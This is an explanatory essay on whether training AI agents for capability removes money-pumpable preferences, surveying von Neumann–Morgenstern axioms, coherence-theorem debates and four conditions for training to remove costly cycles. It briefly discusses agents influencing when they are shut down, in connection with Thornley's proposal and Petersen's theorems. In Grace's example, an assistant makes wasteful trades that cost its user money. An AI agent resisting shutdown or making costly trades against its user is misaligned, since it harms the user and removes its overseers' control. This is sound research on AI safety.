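# Does training for capability remove exploitable preferences from AI agents?

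## Exploitable preferences and how training selects

An AI agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf, for example by booking a flight or buying parts, rather than only giving advice. Most agents now run on large language models, which are neural networks that developers train first on text and then on ratings and tasks. An agent that handles money can lose some of it because of how its own choices combine. Another party may be able to lead it through a series of steps, each of which it accepts, to a worse position than one it could have kept for free. An agent that has a stable tendency to choose in ways that allow this has an exploitable disposition.

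Some AI safety researchers have long predicted that exploitable preferences will disappear as agents become more capable. They argue that these preferences hurt an agent's performance, so whatever improves its performance will tend to remove them. If the prediction is right, people can reason about very capable agents as consistently pursuing some goal, and can expect this weakness to fade without special effort. If it is wrong, an agent could outperform human experts at most of its work and still pay money for nothing when someone finds the right series of offers.

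Most philosophers use "preference" for a judgement that explains a person's choices, while many economists use it for the pattern of choices itself. The second use is safer for an AI agent, so below, "the agent prefers A to B" means that it tends to choose A when it can have either. This doesn't imply that the agent has feelings or desires.

### A money pump in three trades

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and 100 units.

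A trader offers the agent C in exchange for A and 1 unit. The agent prefers C to A, so it accepts and now has C and 99 units. The trader then offers B for C and 1 unit, and the agent accepts, which leaves it with B and 98 units. Finally, the trader offers A for B and 1 unit. The agent accepts again and is back to holding A, but with 97 units instead of the original 100. Nothing in its preferences stops the trader from repeating the cycle. A money pump is a series of trades like this one, in which the agent accepts every trade but ends up worse off by its own preferences.

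A person can have cyclic preferences even when each comparison looks reasonable. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, a new professor can choose a full professorship at $5,000, an associate post at $5,500 or an assistant post at $6,000. He will give up $500 to move up one rank, but he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because it pays $1,000 more. His dean collects $20 for every change of contract, so after three changes the professor has his first contract back and $60 less.

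The simple pump works only on an agent that treats each offer as if it were the last. An agent that knows the whole sequence in advance can reason backwards from the end. It can foresee that it would accept the third trade, so accepting the second would leave it with A and less money. It prefers C to that, so it stops after the first trade, having paid 1 unit for something it prefers to A.

Gustafsson shows that a trader can exploit this agent too by changing the order of the offers. The trader first offers to leave the agent with A and go away in return for 1 unit. If the agent refuses, the trader offers B for A at no charge, and if it refuses again, C for A at no charge. The agent would accept the last offer. So at the second offer it is choosing between B and C, and it would take B. At the first offer, it is therefore choosing between B and A minus 1 unit. It prefers A to B by more than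 a unit, so it pays, even though it could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

A dominated strategy is one that does worse, by the agent's own preferences, than another available strategy. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of a trader called Alice who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange, makes three swaps and ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. She would have done better not to trade, however many apples an orange is worth to her.

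A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's stated probabilities, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. The idea goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. The encyclopedia's supplement on the subject gives a minimal example. Someone is 51% confident that a statement is true and 51% confident that it is false, so she will pay 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true and another 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is false. The two tickets cost her $1.02 and pay $1 in total, so she loses two cents either way.

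### The four axioms

Preferences can be inconsistent in ways other than cycles. In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out what became the standard conditions for consistent preferences between gambles. An agent that meets all of them chooses as if it had assigned each outcome a number, called its utility, and always took the gamble with the highest expected utility. A gamble that gives outcome *k* with probability *p*ₖ has expected utility Σ *p*ₖ*u*ₖ, where *u*ₖ is the utility of outcome *k*.

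The utilities come from the agent's choices. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. With Cardiff's utility set at 1 and Amsterdam's at 0, Bangkok has utility 3/4 if she finds a guaranteed trip there exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The theorem concerns how choices can be described, so it doesn't require the traveller or a neural network to represent such numbers internally.

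The four conditions, or axioms, are these, each with a way to break it:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent ranks one above the other or treats them as exactly equal. Someone who cannot decide between an apple and an orange, and still cannot when a penny comes with the apple, breaks it. (Had the two been exactly equal, the penny would have settled the matter.)
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A coffee drinker breaks it if he cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar, and so prefers one lump to two and two to three for his health, but can taste the difference between one and three and prefers three.
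- Independence: if the agent prefers one gamble to another, it keeps that preference when both become less likely by the same factor and the same third outcome fills the gap. Someone who takes a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million, but a 45% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million, breaks it.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B. Someone who prefers two dollars to one, and one dollar to death, but would accept no risk of death at all for the second dollar, breaks it.

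The independence case is the least obvious, and Yudkowsky shows on Arbital how it can cost money. The second pair of gambles is the first pair with a coin toss added before it. On heads the player gets nothing, and on tails she plays the first pair. A switch decides which gamble she will face, and it starts on the $1 million side. Before the toss, she pays a penny to move it to the $5 million side. When the coin lands tails, she faces a choice between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so she pays another penny to move the switch back.

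Conformity to axioms like these, or to the axioms of probability, is usually called "coherence", so it matters which axioms a given writer means. Gustafsson finds money pumps against agents that violate any of the first three axioms, but only something close to a money pump against agents that violate continuity. Philosophers dispute how much such arguments prove.

### Inconsistency, noise, exploitation and error

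Evidence about AI systems usually comes from asking a model many questions and finding that its answers are inconsistent. This is a much weaker finding than a completed money pump, which researchers rarely demonstrate. Suppose an agent buys laptops for an office.

An AI agent asked to compare laptop A with laptop B recommends A, but when B is listed first, it recommends B. This inconsistency may well be a sign of trouble, but no money has changed hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch books lists several reasons why incoherent betting odds need not lead to a loss: there may be no clever bookmaker around, the agent can refuse to bet, and a bookmaker who took the other side of the same bets would give the agent a sure gain.

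A model's recommendation can also change when the question is word for word the same each time. Language models normally produce text by sampling at random from a probability distribution, so some variation is expected. This variation can look like a preference cycle. If an agent tossed a fair coin to choose between each pair of three options, two of the eight equally likely patterns of choices would be cycles. The agent would therefore produce a cycle a quarter of the time without having any settled cyclic preference.

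Suppose a dealer offers to sell the agent laptop A, then to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, charging a fee for each swap. If the agent accepts every offer but, by its own preferences, would have been better off refusing to deal at the start, the dealer has caused it a loss.

Finally, the agent might misread a specification and pay $900 for a machine with half the memory it wanted. This is a mistake, but the agent's preferences may still satisfy all four axioms. The remedy is better information or better arithmetic. A seller may profit from the error, even on purpose, without the buyer's preferences being at fault. Gustafsson similarly holds that a money-pump argument has force only if the agent knows the whole set-up in advance, because losing to someone who knows more need not be irrational.

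Only the dealer's round trip is exploitation in the strict sense. The definition requires another party who can arrange the steps, an agent that accepts them, and a loss by the agent's own standards that it could have avoided with what it knew. An inconsistent answer doesn't involve that loss, and random variation may not even involve the stable tendency. A plain mistake does involve a loss, but the loss comes from a false belief or a slip, which could happen to an agent with perfectly ordered preferences.

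The boundaries are not strict. A trader can profit from an agent whose choices waver by repeating an offer until the agent happens to accept, then doing the same with the reverse offer. Showing exploitation in that case would require measuring how much money the agent loses, because a measure of how much it wavers does not give that amount.

Some writers also use "exploited" more broadly. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009, *AGI-08 Talk*) counts a system as exploited if it "loses resources with no compensating benefit, according to its own values". That includes an agent that drives in circles between three cities, even if nobody profits from it. Someone could easily take advantage of such an agent, but until someone does, it is only wasting fuel.

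### What training adjusts

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, and training consists of changing them. Developers usually do this in three stages.

The first is next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Raising *p* from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the loss from about 1.39 to about 0.69. An algorithm called gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight *w* would affect the loss *L*, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss by replacing *w* with *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*, where η sets the step size. Over trillions of tokens, this fits the network to text people have written, including any inconsistent preferences they expressed in it.

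In the second stage, developers train the model on human preferences. People compare two responses to the same request and mark the better one. In the most common version, developers train a second network to predict these judgments, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, usually with a penalty for changing too much from the original model. This stage changes which of the many possible continuations the model tends to give. It uses the raters' preferences between responses, not the model's own preferences between outcomes, so a model whose responses are rated highly may not make well-ordered choices.

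The third stage is reinforcement learning on tasks. The model attempts a problem, often many times, and each attempt is scored, for example by whether the code passes its tests or the answer is correct. The algorithm then makes the steps in higher-scoring attempts more probable and those in lower-scoring attempts less probable. An agent may take hundreds of actions in a single attempt, so if the tasks include trades, a habit of wasteful trading could lower the score most directly at this stage.

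All three stages change the weights of the same model, but each uses a different training signal, which is the quantity that training raises or lowers. The first stage lowers prediction loss, the second raises a human rating or a prediction of one, and the third raises a task reward.

People often say that training "selects" for some dispositions and against others, but this is partly a figure of speech. In natural selection, many organisms vary and some leave more descendants. Gradient descent repeatedly alters a single network, so there are no rival networks for a less exploitable one to outcompete. Some literal selection does occur, because reinforcement learning favours some attempts over others, and developers abandon disappointing training runs and release the version that tests best. But training mostly works by adjusting the network, and a disposition changes only if the adjustments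 happen to affect it. "Selection pressure" is still a convenient name for the push that a training signal exerts for or against a disposition, provided readers understand that the push is zero where the disposition never affects the signal.

### Where the claim comes from

Omohundro made the argument in a 2007 lecture on self-improving AI, transcribed in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). Earlier theorists had started from axioms that a rational person was supposed to accept. Omohundro thought it was a stronger argument to show that breaking the axioms leaves a system worse off, and he called the places where this happens "vulnerabilities". He argued that a system able to rewrite itself would find and remove its vulnerabilities, whatever design it started from, and would end up close to the rational agent of economics textbooks. The abstract of his paper *The Basic AI Drives*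 (2008) has the same conclusion.

This was a claim about systems that inspect and modify themselves. Omohundro was more cautious about processes that shape a system from outside. He described a bird that spent hours a day for a month flying at its own reflection in a car bumper. He argued that evolution would have removed the habit if the bird's ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, but that evolution creates pressure to be rational "only in the situations that actually occur". In the later talk he said the same of economic competition, which presses only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. Training by gradient descent looks more like the bird's case, so his argument about self-modification needs further support before it can be applied to training.

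Yudkowsky gave the more general version in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. His example, adapted from Omohundro, is an agent that pays $50 for each of three taxi rides and ends up in the city where it started, $150 poorer. The agent or its programmers might notice the waste and correct the behaviour. Yudkowsky thinks it could also be removed without anyone recognising it as irrational, as long as the loss registers as a loss. He expects reinforcement learning, among other processes, to favour removing the loss when that takes a reasonable amount of computation. Optimisation that is strong and general enough should therefore remove any dominated behaviour that has an alternative requiring little computation.

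Applied to present methods, the claim under test is that training an agent for competence removes its exploitable dispositions because they lower the scores that training raises. Yudkowsky himself allows that some inconsistencies might do the agent no damage, in which case removing them would bring no benefit, and that some form of training might produce a highly capable agent while reliably leaving a particular kind of incoherence in place. *AI prediction case study 5*, an early critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the expected utility theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become rational. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), accepts that there is some pressure towards coherence, under conditions that may or may not hold, but thinks it could be so weak that it is often irrelevant.

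## What the theorems say about avoiding sure losses

People who predict that capable agents will lose their exploitable preferences often make the stronger prediction that these agents will maximise expected utility. The second prediction follows from the first only with extra assumptions, and researchers disagree about whether a capable agent would satisfy them. People who make the stronger prediction tend to treat the link as a mathematical fact. They argue that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a dominated strategy, so an agent that never chooses one must be a maximiser. If that were right, the link would hold for any agent, however it was produced, and we could assess it before considering training.

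### Representation theorems and money-pump arguments

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's representation theorem establishes that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if they rank options by the expected value of some utility function. The theorem doesn't involve traders or losses, so if an agent breaks an axiom, it follows only that no utility function represents its preferences in this way.

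A money-pump argument is meant to show that an agent whose preferences break an axiom can be led into a loss. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the general form, in which the agent breaks the axiom but is "otherwise rational". That condition depends on assumptions about how the agent turns preferences into choices: whether it looks ahead, what it expects itself to do later, and whether an offer it has already refused affects what it does next. Someone who rejects one of these assumptions can accept the mathematics and still deny that the agent will lose anything.

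In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that AI safety researchers had misinterpreted "coherence theorems" for more than a decade. They often cited these theorems as proof that any agent that isn't an expected utility maximiser is liable to choose dominated strategies. Thornley went through the theorems they cited and found that none of them proves this. Dominated strategies don't appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, or in a later one by the statistician Leonard Savage that derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book results do involve sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's probabilities, so an agent that meets those constraints could still have cyclic preferences.

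The nearest candidate for a proof that agents must have complete and transitive preferences to avoid domination is the complete class theorem, from statistics. It concerns policies, which are rules for what to do given what one observes. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances. However, the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive, so it can't show that avoiding domination requires them.

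The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought this was unfair to the people Thornley criticised, because every theorem has conditions and anyone who puts a theorem into English leaves some of it out. He also gave a small theorem that does start from the absence of money pumps. Let *P*(x, y) be the amount an agent would pay to move from x to y, with a negative amount meaning the agent would have to be paid. If no round trip has payments adding up to more than zero, and *P*(A, B) and *P*(B, C) are both positive, then *P*(C, A) must be negative. Otherwise a trader could lead the agent from A to B to C and back to A at a profit.

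Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, which is much weaker than establishing all four axioms. Shah acknowledged that his set-up assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every pair. By the end they agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether anyone had made a serious error.

*Let's look for coherence theorems*, a post by a reader of this exchange, states the missing theorem as a conjecture about games and gives a counterexample. A whole number is hidden from the player, who may pass or name a number. She loses if she names the hidden number and wins if she names any other. She prefers winning to passing and passing to losing. Passing is undominated, because any number she names might be the hidden one. But it doesn't maximise expected utility for any probabilities and utilities. Because there are infinitely many numbers,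 whatever her probabilities are, some number is so unlikely to be the hidden one that naming it has higher expected utility than passing, however bad losing is.

A commenter on the post objected that a player who always passes is giving up free money, so avoiding domination is too weak a test of good play. The author replied that the player can judge the odds only if she has probabilities, and the theorem was supposed to show that she must have them. This reply seems right, but the example depends on an infinite supply of numbers. The post leaves open whether the conjecture holds for games with a fixed maximum number of turns, which are closer to anything an AI agent will play.

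### Trading down through an option it cannot rank

Completeness matters more than the other axioms here. An agent with incomplete preferences isn't an expected utility maximiser. Gustafsson's money pumps against violations of the other three axioms also assume complete preferences, so if an agent can safely leave some pairs of options unranked, those pumps don't apply to it as they stand.

Suppose an agent can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, to use Thornley's example, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change this. Let A be the egg with the dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus and starts with A.

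1. A dealer offers B for A. The agent doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept.
2. The dealer offers A-minus for B. The agent doesn't prefer B to A-minus, so it may accept again.
3. The agent now has the egg without the dollar, though it could have kept both by refusing to trade.

This pump differs from the one against cyclic preferences in that an agent with cyclic preferences wants to make each trade, while this agent just has no objection. Philosophers call a pump "forcing" if the agent's preferences require it to take the loss and "non-forcing" if they only permit it. An agent that tossed a fair coin whenever it couldn't rank two options would accept both trades a quarter of the time.

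Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down. The agent turned down A when it accepted B. A-minus is worse than A, so the agent refuses the second trade and keeps the album. It ends up with A or B, neither of which it ranks below what it started with.

The policy never makes the agent act against its own preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent looks ahead and knows which offers are coming. Suppose the agent has turned down X and later has to choose between P and Q. The policy forbids P because P is worse than X, so the agent must take Q. This goes against its preferences only if it prefers P to Q. But then, by transitivity, Q is also worse than X. An agent that looked ahead would have seen that turning down X could lead only to something worse, so it would not have turned down X.

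Gustafsson's argument excludes such policies by assuming what he calls decision-tree separability, meaning that whether an option is rational at a given point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. At the second trade, the agent can reach B and A-minus but no longer A, so under this assumption it doesn't matter that it once had A. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies separability as the assumption that rules out an agent remembering what it has refused. The assumption is doubtful as a prediction about machines, since a program can easily keep a record of its trades and consult it, though a philosopher may have reasons to think that a rational agent shouldn't take lost options into account. But an agent that begins each session without such a record can't follow the policy, and a dealer could wait until a later session to make the second offer.

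### Petersen's theorems

Sami Petersen made this reasoning rigorous in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He was motivated by Thornley's proposal to design agents that don't rank an early shutdown against a late one, in the hope that they won't try to influence when shutdown happens. The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell had objected that agents with such gaps in their preferences would choose dominated strategies.

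Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to take a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never takes a sure loss that they merely permit. His rule for achieving both is called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent first discards any plan still open to it that it likes less than another, along with any that it regards as exactly equal to a discarded plan. It then discards any remaining plan that it liked less than another at an earlier point, and can pick any plan that is left. In the egg case, the agent initially liked the plan that ends with A-minus less than keeping A, but it didn't like the plan that ends with B less than any other, so at the second trade it keeps B.

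The rule works even for incomplete or intransitive preferences, as long as they contain no loop in which the agent likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one to the next. Petersen proves that an agent with such preferences escapes every forcing pump even if it never looks ahead, provided chance plays no part. If it plans ahead and follows his rule, it also escapes the non-forcing ones. This still holds when chance events intervene, as long as their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. If the agent instead reasons backwards from what it expects itself to do later, the result holds without that condition on the probabilities.

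Petersen argues that an agent that knows what choices may lie ahead won't end up with complete preferences, however long it follows this rule, because the rule limits which outcomes it can reach but leaves it free to choose among them. But if an agent picks B over A and then gets an unexpected offer of A-minus, it will reliably refuse, so it now acts as if it ranked B above A-minus.

He shows that this effect is limited. Suppose the options fall into groups, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. However many surprises there are, the agent can still choose among at least as many options as there are groups.

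### Complete in all but name

In the discussion attached to *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that the agent settles on a plan at the start and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. On this view, Petersen's rule moves all of the completion to the first moment instead of preventing it. Someone who wants an agent to leave its off switch alone cares about what it does, so they would not be reassured that a different plan was also acceptable before it began.

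Petersen replied that a single choice doesn't reveal a complete ranking. An agent offered A, B and A-plus, where A-plus is slightly better than A and B is comparable to neither, will take A-plus or B. Taking B doesn't show that the agent prefers B to A-plus, because it might take A-plus the next time. It also doesn't show that the agent regards the two as equal, because then the agent would have to prefer B to A, and it doesn't. Petersen also agreed with Wentworth that having several acceptable plans is not enough to make an agent safe to shut down, and said that Thornley's proposal contains further requirements for this.

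Wentworth's objection is stronger if "prefers" means "tends to choose". In that sense, an agent that has turned down A prefers B to A-minus. But it has this preference only because of its history. If it had started with B and never seen A, it might have accepted A-minus. No single ranking of the three options describes both cases. An observer may therefore need to watch the agent start many games from different positions to tell it from a utility maximiser.

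### Committees that leave gains on the table

Wentworth's earlier work had argued for incomplete preferences. *Why Subagents?* considers an agent that keeps pepperoni pizza when it has pepperoni and mushroom when it has mushroom. Because it won't trade in either direction, nobody can exploit it through a series of trades. More than one scoring of the toppings fits its choices, with mushroom above pepperoni in one and below it in another. Wentworth suggests treating the agent as a committee in which each member has its own utility function and trades happen only if no member objects. He had started by asking what utility function the world's financial markets have, and concluded that a market of utility-maximising traders can be impossible to exploit without having a utility function itself.

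In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a committee wouldn't last, because its members would do better by completing their joint preferences. Suppose the committee has A, and a dealer will swap A for B and then B for A-plus. Every member prefers A-plus to A, but a member who ranks A above B vetoes the first trade, so the committee never gets A-plus. It loses nothing it had but passes up a free gain. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* makes the same distinction. Showing that nobody can pump money out of a system isn't enough to show that it has a utility function. One must also show that it doesn't pass up free money.

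Thornley blames the practice of voting on each trade separately. A committee that voted on whole plans would accept B to get A-plus, and no member would have to change its preferences between A and B. Petersen's rule has the same effect.

Wentworth and Lorell's argument is harder to reject when trades depend on chance. Suppose a committee has two members, who each value its current holding at 4. A coin toss will decide whether a dealer offers a trade worth 10 to the first member and 0 to the second, or one worth 0 to the first and 10 to the second. If the members vote after the toss, one of them will veto the trade either way, and both will stay at 4. If they agree beforehand to accept either trade, each has an expected value of 5. So they should agree beforehand, and the committee will then accept a trade that one member would otherwise have vetoed.

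More generally, if a committee can also toss its own coins, any plan that it cannot improve for one member without making another worse off maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities, which is itself a utility function. A committee that never passes up a free gain therefore acts like an expected utility maximiser within a single game that it fully understands. The members' preferences don't determine the weights, though, and the committee might settle on different ones in a new game that wasn't part of the plan. The result supports most of what Wentworth claims about behaviour in any one game, but it doesn't show that an agent must lose money if it leaves gaps in its preferences.

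The coin toss also shows how giving up completeness can make the other axioms harder to keep. The members prefer the toss to the present holding, although they don't jointly prefer either of its possible results to that holding. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) treats this pattern as a defect. Under the axiom of negative dominance, an agent may prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. The paper proves that this axiom is incompatible with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes, and it proposes dropping independence rather than negative dominance.

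### Keeping to a plan

An agent that violates independence can also suffer a sure loss. In Yudkowsky's example, a gambler pays a penny to move a switch and another to move it back. She loses both pennies because she decides afresh at each step.

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed that an agent could instead choose a plan at the start and carry it out, which he called resolute choice. A resolute gambler plans to pay the first penny and then leave the switch on the $5 million side, and she leaves it there when the coin lands tails. She never pays the second penny and ends up with the gamble she wanted at the outset. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) accepts that a resolute agent can depart from expected utility maximisation without choosing a dominated strategy.

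The drawback is that when the coin lands tails, she must turn down the certain million that she now prefers. This makes resolute choice more demanding than Thornley's policy for incomplete preferences, which never requires the agent to go against a strict preference. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* describes whether anyone could psychologically manage this as a fundamental problem. Resolute choice is also harder to compute. The usual way to solve a long series of choices is to start from the last one and work backwards, treating each remaining part of the problem separately. An agent whose choices depend on its earlier plans can't rely on that method alone.

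Many people dislike betting on unknown chances. Given a fair coin and an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions, they would rather bet on heads than on red, and on tails than on black. No probabilities for red and black explain both choices, since red and black can't both be less likely than a half. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, show how a trader could exploit these preferences.

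Suppose a person with these preferences is about to learn whether the coin and the ball "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they match, bets on heads and on red pay in exactly the same cases, so she is content with either. If they don't, red pays when tails does and black pays when heads does, so comparing heads with red amounts to comparing heads with tails. Suppose she then likes tails at least as much as heads. (If she likes heads more, the same argument works with tails and black in place of heads and red.) So although she prefers heads to red now, she knows that she will be willing to take red instead, whatever she learns.

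A trader can exploit this reversal. Suppose the agent holds a ticket on heads with a small penalty attached. The trader offers to let her keep it, without learning anything further, if she accepts a second small penalty. If she declines, she will learn whether the two match, and he will then offer to swap her ticket for a penalty-free ticket on red. She foresees that she would agree to the swap, because by then red without a penalty will look better to her than heads with one. For now, she prefers heads with two penalties to red with none, so she takes the second penalty, although she could have kept her ticket without it by refusing both offers.

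The argument applies to agents with complete and transitive preferences who think ahead about their later choices, and Elga and Gustafsson give a variant for agents who don't think ahead. It requires an agent to ignore possibilities it has learned are false, which is hard to object to. It also requires the agent to choose by its preferences at the time, so a resolute agent, which sticks to its earlier plan, could keep its ticket and never pay. Elga and Gustafsson note that some philosophers use resolute choice to block such arguments and that others criticise it.

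### Utility over whole histories

So far, "outcome" has meant something like an egg, a pizza or a sum of money. Shah pointed out that without some limit on what counts as an outcome, every possible agent maximises expected utility. For any pattern of behaviour, we can assign utility 1 to every complete history of the world in which the agent behaves that way and 0 to every other history. The agent's actual behaviour then has the highest expected utility available. This works even for the agent that pays 3 units to go from A to C to B and back to A, if it values having made those trades above everything else.

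The claim that capable agents will maximise expected utility therefore rules out no behaviour unless one specifies what the utility depends on. The natural restriction is that it depends only on what the agent has at the end, such as goods or money, and not on how the agent got it. The agent that traded in a circle then ends up with the same A and 3 fewer units of money, which is worse than not trading under any utility function that increases with money. Shah concludes that coherence theorems alone can't establish that an AI system will pursue goals in the world, and that anyone who expects this needs a separate argument.

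Wentworth's toy coherence theorem of 2024 includes the restriction in its assumptions. An agent moves between states one step at a time, its current state and action determine the next state, and only the final state has value. Suppose that the agent can move from any state to any other in one step, but always stays where it is. This policy is optimal from every starting state only if all states are equally good, since otherwise the agent could move to a better one. The theorem is therefore not trivial, because no utility function that values some final states above others makes this behaviour optimal. But the behaviour doesn't involve a loss. Like the agent that won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, the agent that stays put hasn't paid anyone anything. To call its behaviour a mistake, one has to assume that it does value some final states more than others.

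If an agent's preferences are incomplete, the claim that it avoids domination can be almost as uninformative. A commenter on *Let's look for coherence theorems* imagines someone who turns down her first suitor, then refuses every later one because each is worse than the first, and never marries. If she doesn't rank staying single against marrying, she has avoided every dominated option. An agent with enough gaps like this in its preferences could do badly by almost anyone's standards without choosing something it ranks below an alternative. The commenter suspects that strategies that avoid domination will come close to maximising utility if preferences are simple compared with the world the agent acts in. Nobody in that discussion proved this, and the post's author was unconvinced.

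### Which violations cost money

Agents with strictly cyclic preferences are the clearest case, since a trader can lead them into a sure loss even if they reason backwards from the last offer. Older arguments for this assumed that the agent would expect to choose rationally even at points it could reach only by first choosing irrationally. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* avoids this assumption by using a series of offers in which reasoning backwards always leads the agent to choose a move that ends the trading.

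Milder failures of transitivity are harder to exploit. An agent may be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but prefer A to C. A trader can offer free swaps from A to B and from B to C, then charge for the return to A, but the agent need not accept swaps it is indifferent about. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, explains that the classic pump doesn't cover such cases. Gustafsson had extended it to them in 2010 by replacing the three options with three lotteries and adding a dominance principle for choices between lotteries, so the conclusion depends on that principle.

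| What the agent violates | Can a trader force a loss? | What the argument assumes | How the agent could avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity, with a strict cycle | Yes | The agent chooses by its current preferences at each step | Refuse trades it would like to make |
| Transitivity, without a strict cycle | Disputed | A dominance principle for lotteries | Decline swaps between options it regards as equal |
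| Completeness | No, the loss is only permitted | Offers already refused have no effect on later choices | Remember them and take nothing worse |
| Independence | Yes | The agent decides afresh after each chance event | Keep to the original plan |
| Precise probabilities, through dislike of unknown chances | Yes | Complete and transitive preferences, with each choice made by current preferences | Keep to the original plan |
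| Continuity | Not strictly | Gustafsson finds only something close to a pump | Usually no need |

In most of these cases, an agent can stop losing money without changing its preferences, by remembering which options it has refused or by sticking to a plan. So even if training penalised every such loss, it might produce an agent that remembers more and sticks to its plans better, but whose preferences still violate the axioms.

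## The argument that training removes costly inconsistencies

Training could make agents more consistent even though no theorem proves that it must. The argument is that training will remove inconsistencies that lower an agent's score. This is a claim about what training causes, so most objections to coherence theorems don't refute it. But it may hold for only some inconsistencies, or the effect may be general but too weak to matter.

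### Three versions of the argument

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts Shah's point that any behaviour maximises some utility function. She thinks this settles little, because the question is which behaviour is likely, not which is possible. Behaviour that maximises some strange utility function may still conflict with the preferences that actually produce it.

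Her example is an assistant that offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts $1 off in return for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. If the assistant favours having a membership, having a better one and having more money, but weighs these differently in each comparison, then its own preference for money over nothing gives it a reason to change. An observer could instead say that the assistant just likes agreeing to things.

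Grace calls this a force for coherence and describes three ways it could act. The agent might reform itself, the people or processes that produce the agent might make it more coherent, or coherent agents might outcompete the rest. She expects reform to leave an agent's preferences close to what they were. For example, an agent that will trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to come to want a particular sequence of trades. The reformed agent will also waste less and so pursue its goals more effectively.

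Grace works out only the case of self-reform and expects the other two to be similar, but they may not be. An agent that examines its own preferences could notice a conflict before it causes any loss, whereas gradient descent changes an agent only in response to its score. She also says that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a system that has nothing like preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways, but thinks its makers' preferences would then produce a similar force. If a user refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and his assistant buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, he has a reason to get the assistant changed. This probably better describes the pressure on present AI agents, whose developers hear about it when customers lose money.

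Some defenders of the argument treat money pumps as small selection theorems, meaning results about which agents survive in a given environment. If a population of agents lives among traders who try every possible series of offers, and any agent that runs out of money disappears, then eventually nobody can pump the agents that remain. This is almost certainly true, but only because the environment contains so many determined traders.

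A third version of the argument doesn't depend on traders exploiting the agent. Developers look for programs that can do many different things well, and most long tasks involve giving something up at one step to gain something at another. An agent that trades five apples for two oranges on Monday, then trades the two oranges for four apples on Tuesday, has lost an apple even if nobody set out to take it. An agent that rewrites a piece of code in the morning and restores the old version in the afternoon wastes effort in the same way. Because this sort of waste occurs in thousands of unrelated tasks, training may produce a general habit of making steps fit together rather than thousands of separate corrections. On this view, an AI system that does many impressive things has probably become more coherent through its training.

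The third version is the strongest because it gives a reason to expect improvement in situations that did not come up in training. But it mainly concerns how well an agent pursues a goal it is given. An agent could pursue any such goal without waste and still choose inconsistently between goals.

### Four conditions

Suppose the agent that buys laptops for an office has a preference cycle among three models. Four things have to be true for training to remove the cycle because it is costly.

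1. The cycle causes losses in situations that actually arise. If no dealer ever offers the laptops in the right order, it costs nothing.
2. Those situations occur in training. A dealer who turns up only once the agent is in use has no effect on its weights, unless the developers collect the episode and train on it.
3. The training signal counts the loss. If the reward depends only on whether the office has working laptops by Friday, an agent that paid three unnecessary fees scores as well as one that paid none.
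4. The change that removes the loss also removes the cycle in general. The agent might instead learn to turn down laptop swaps and go on accepting the same series of offers for printers.

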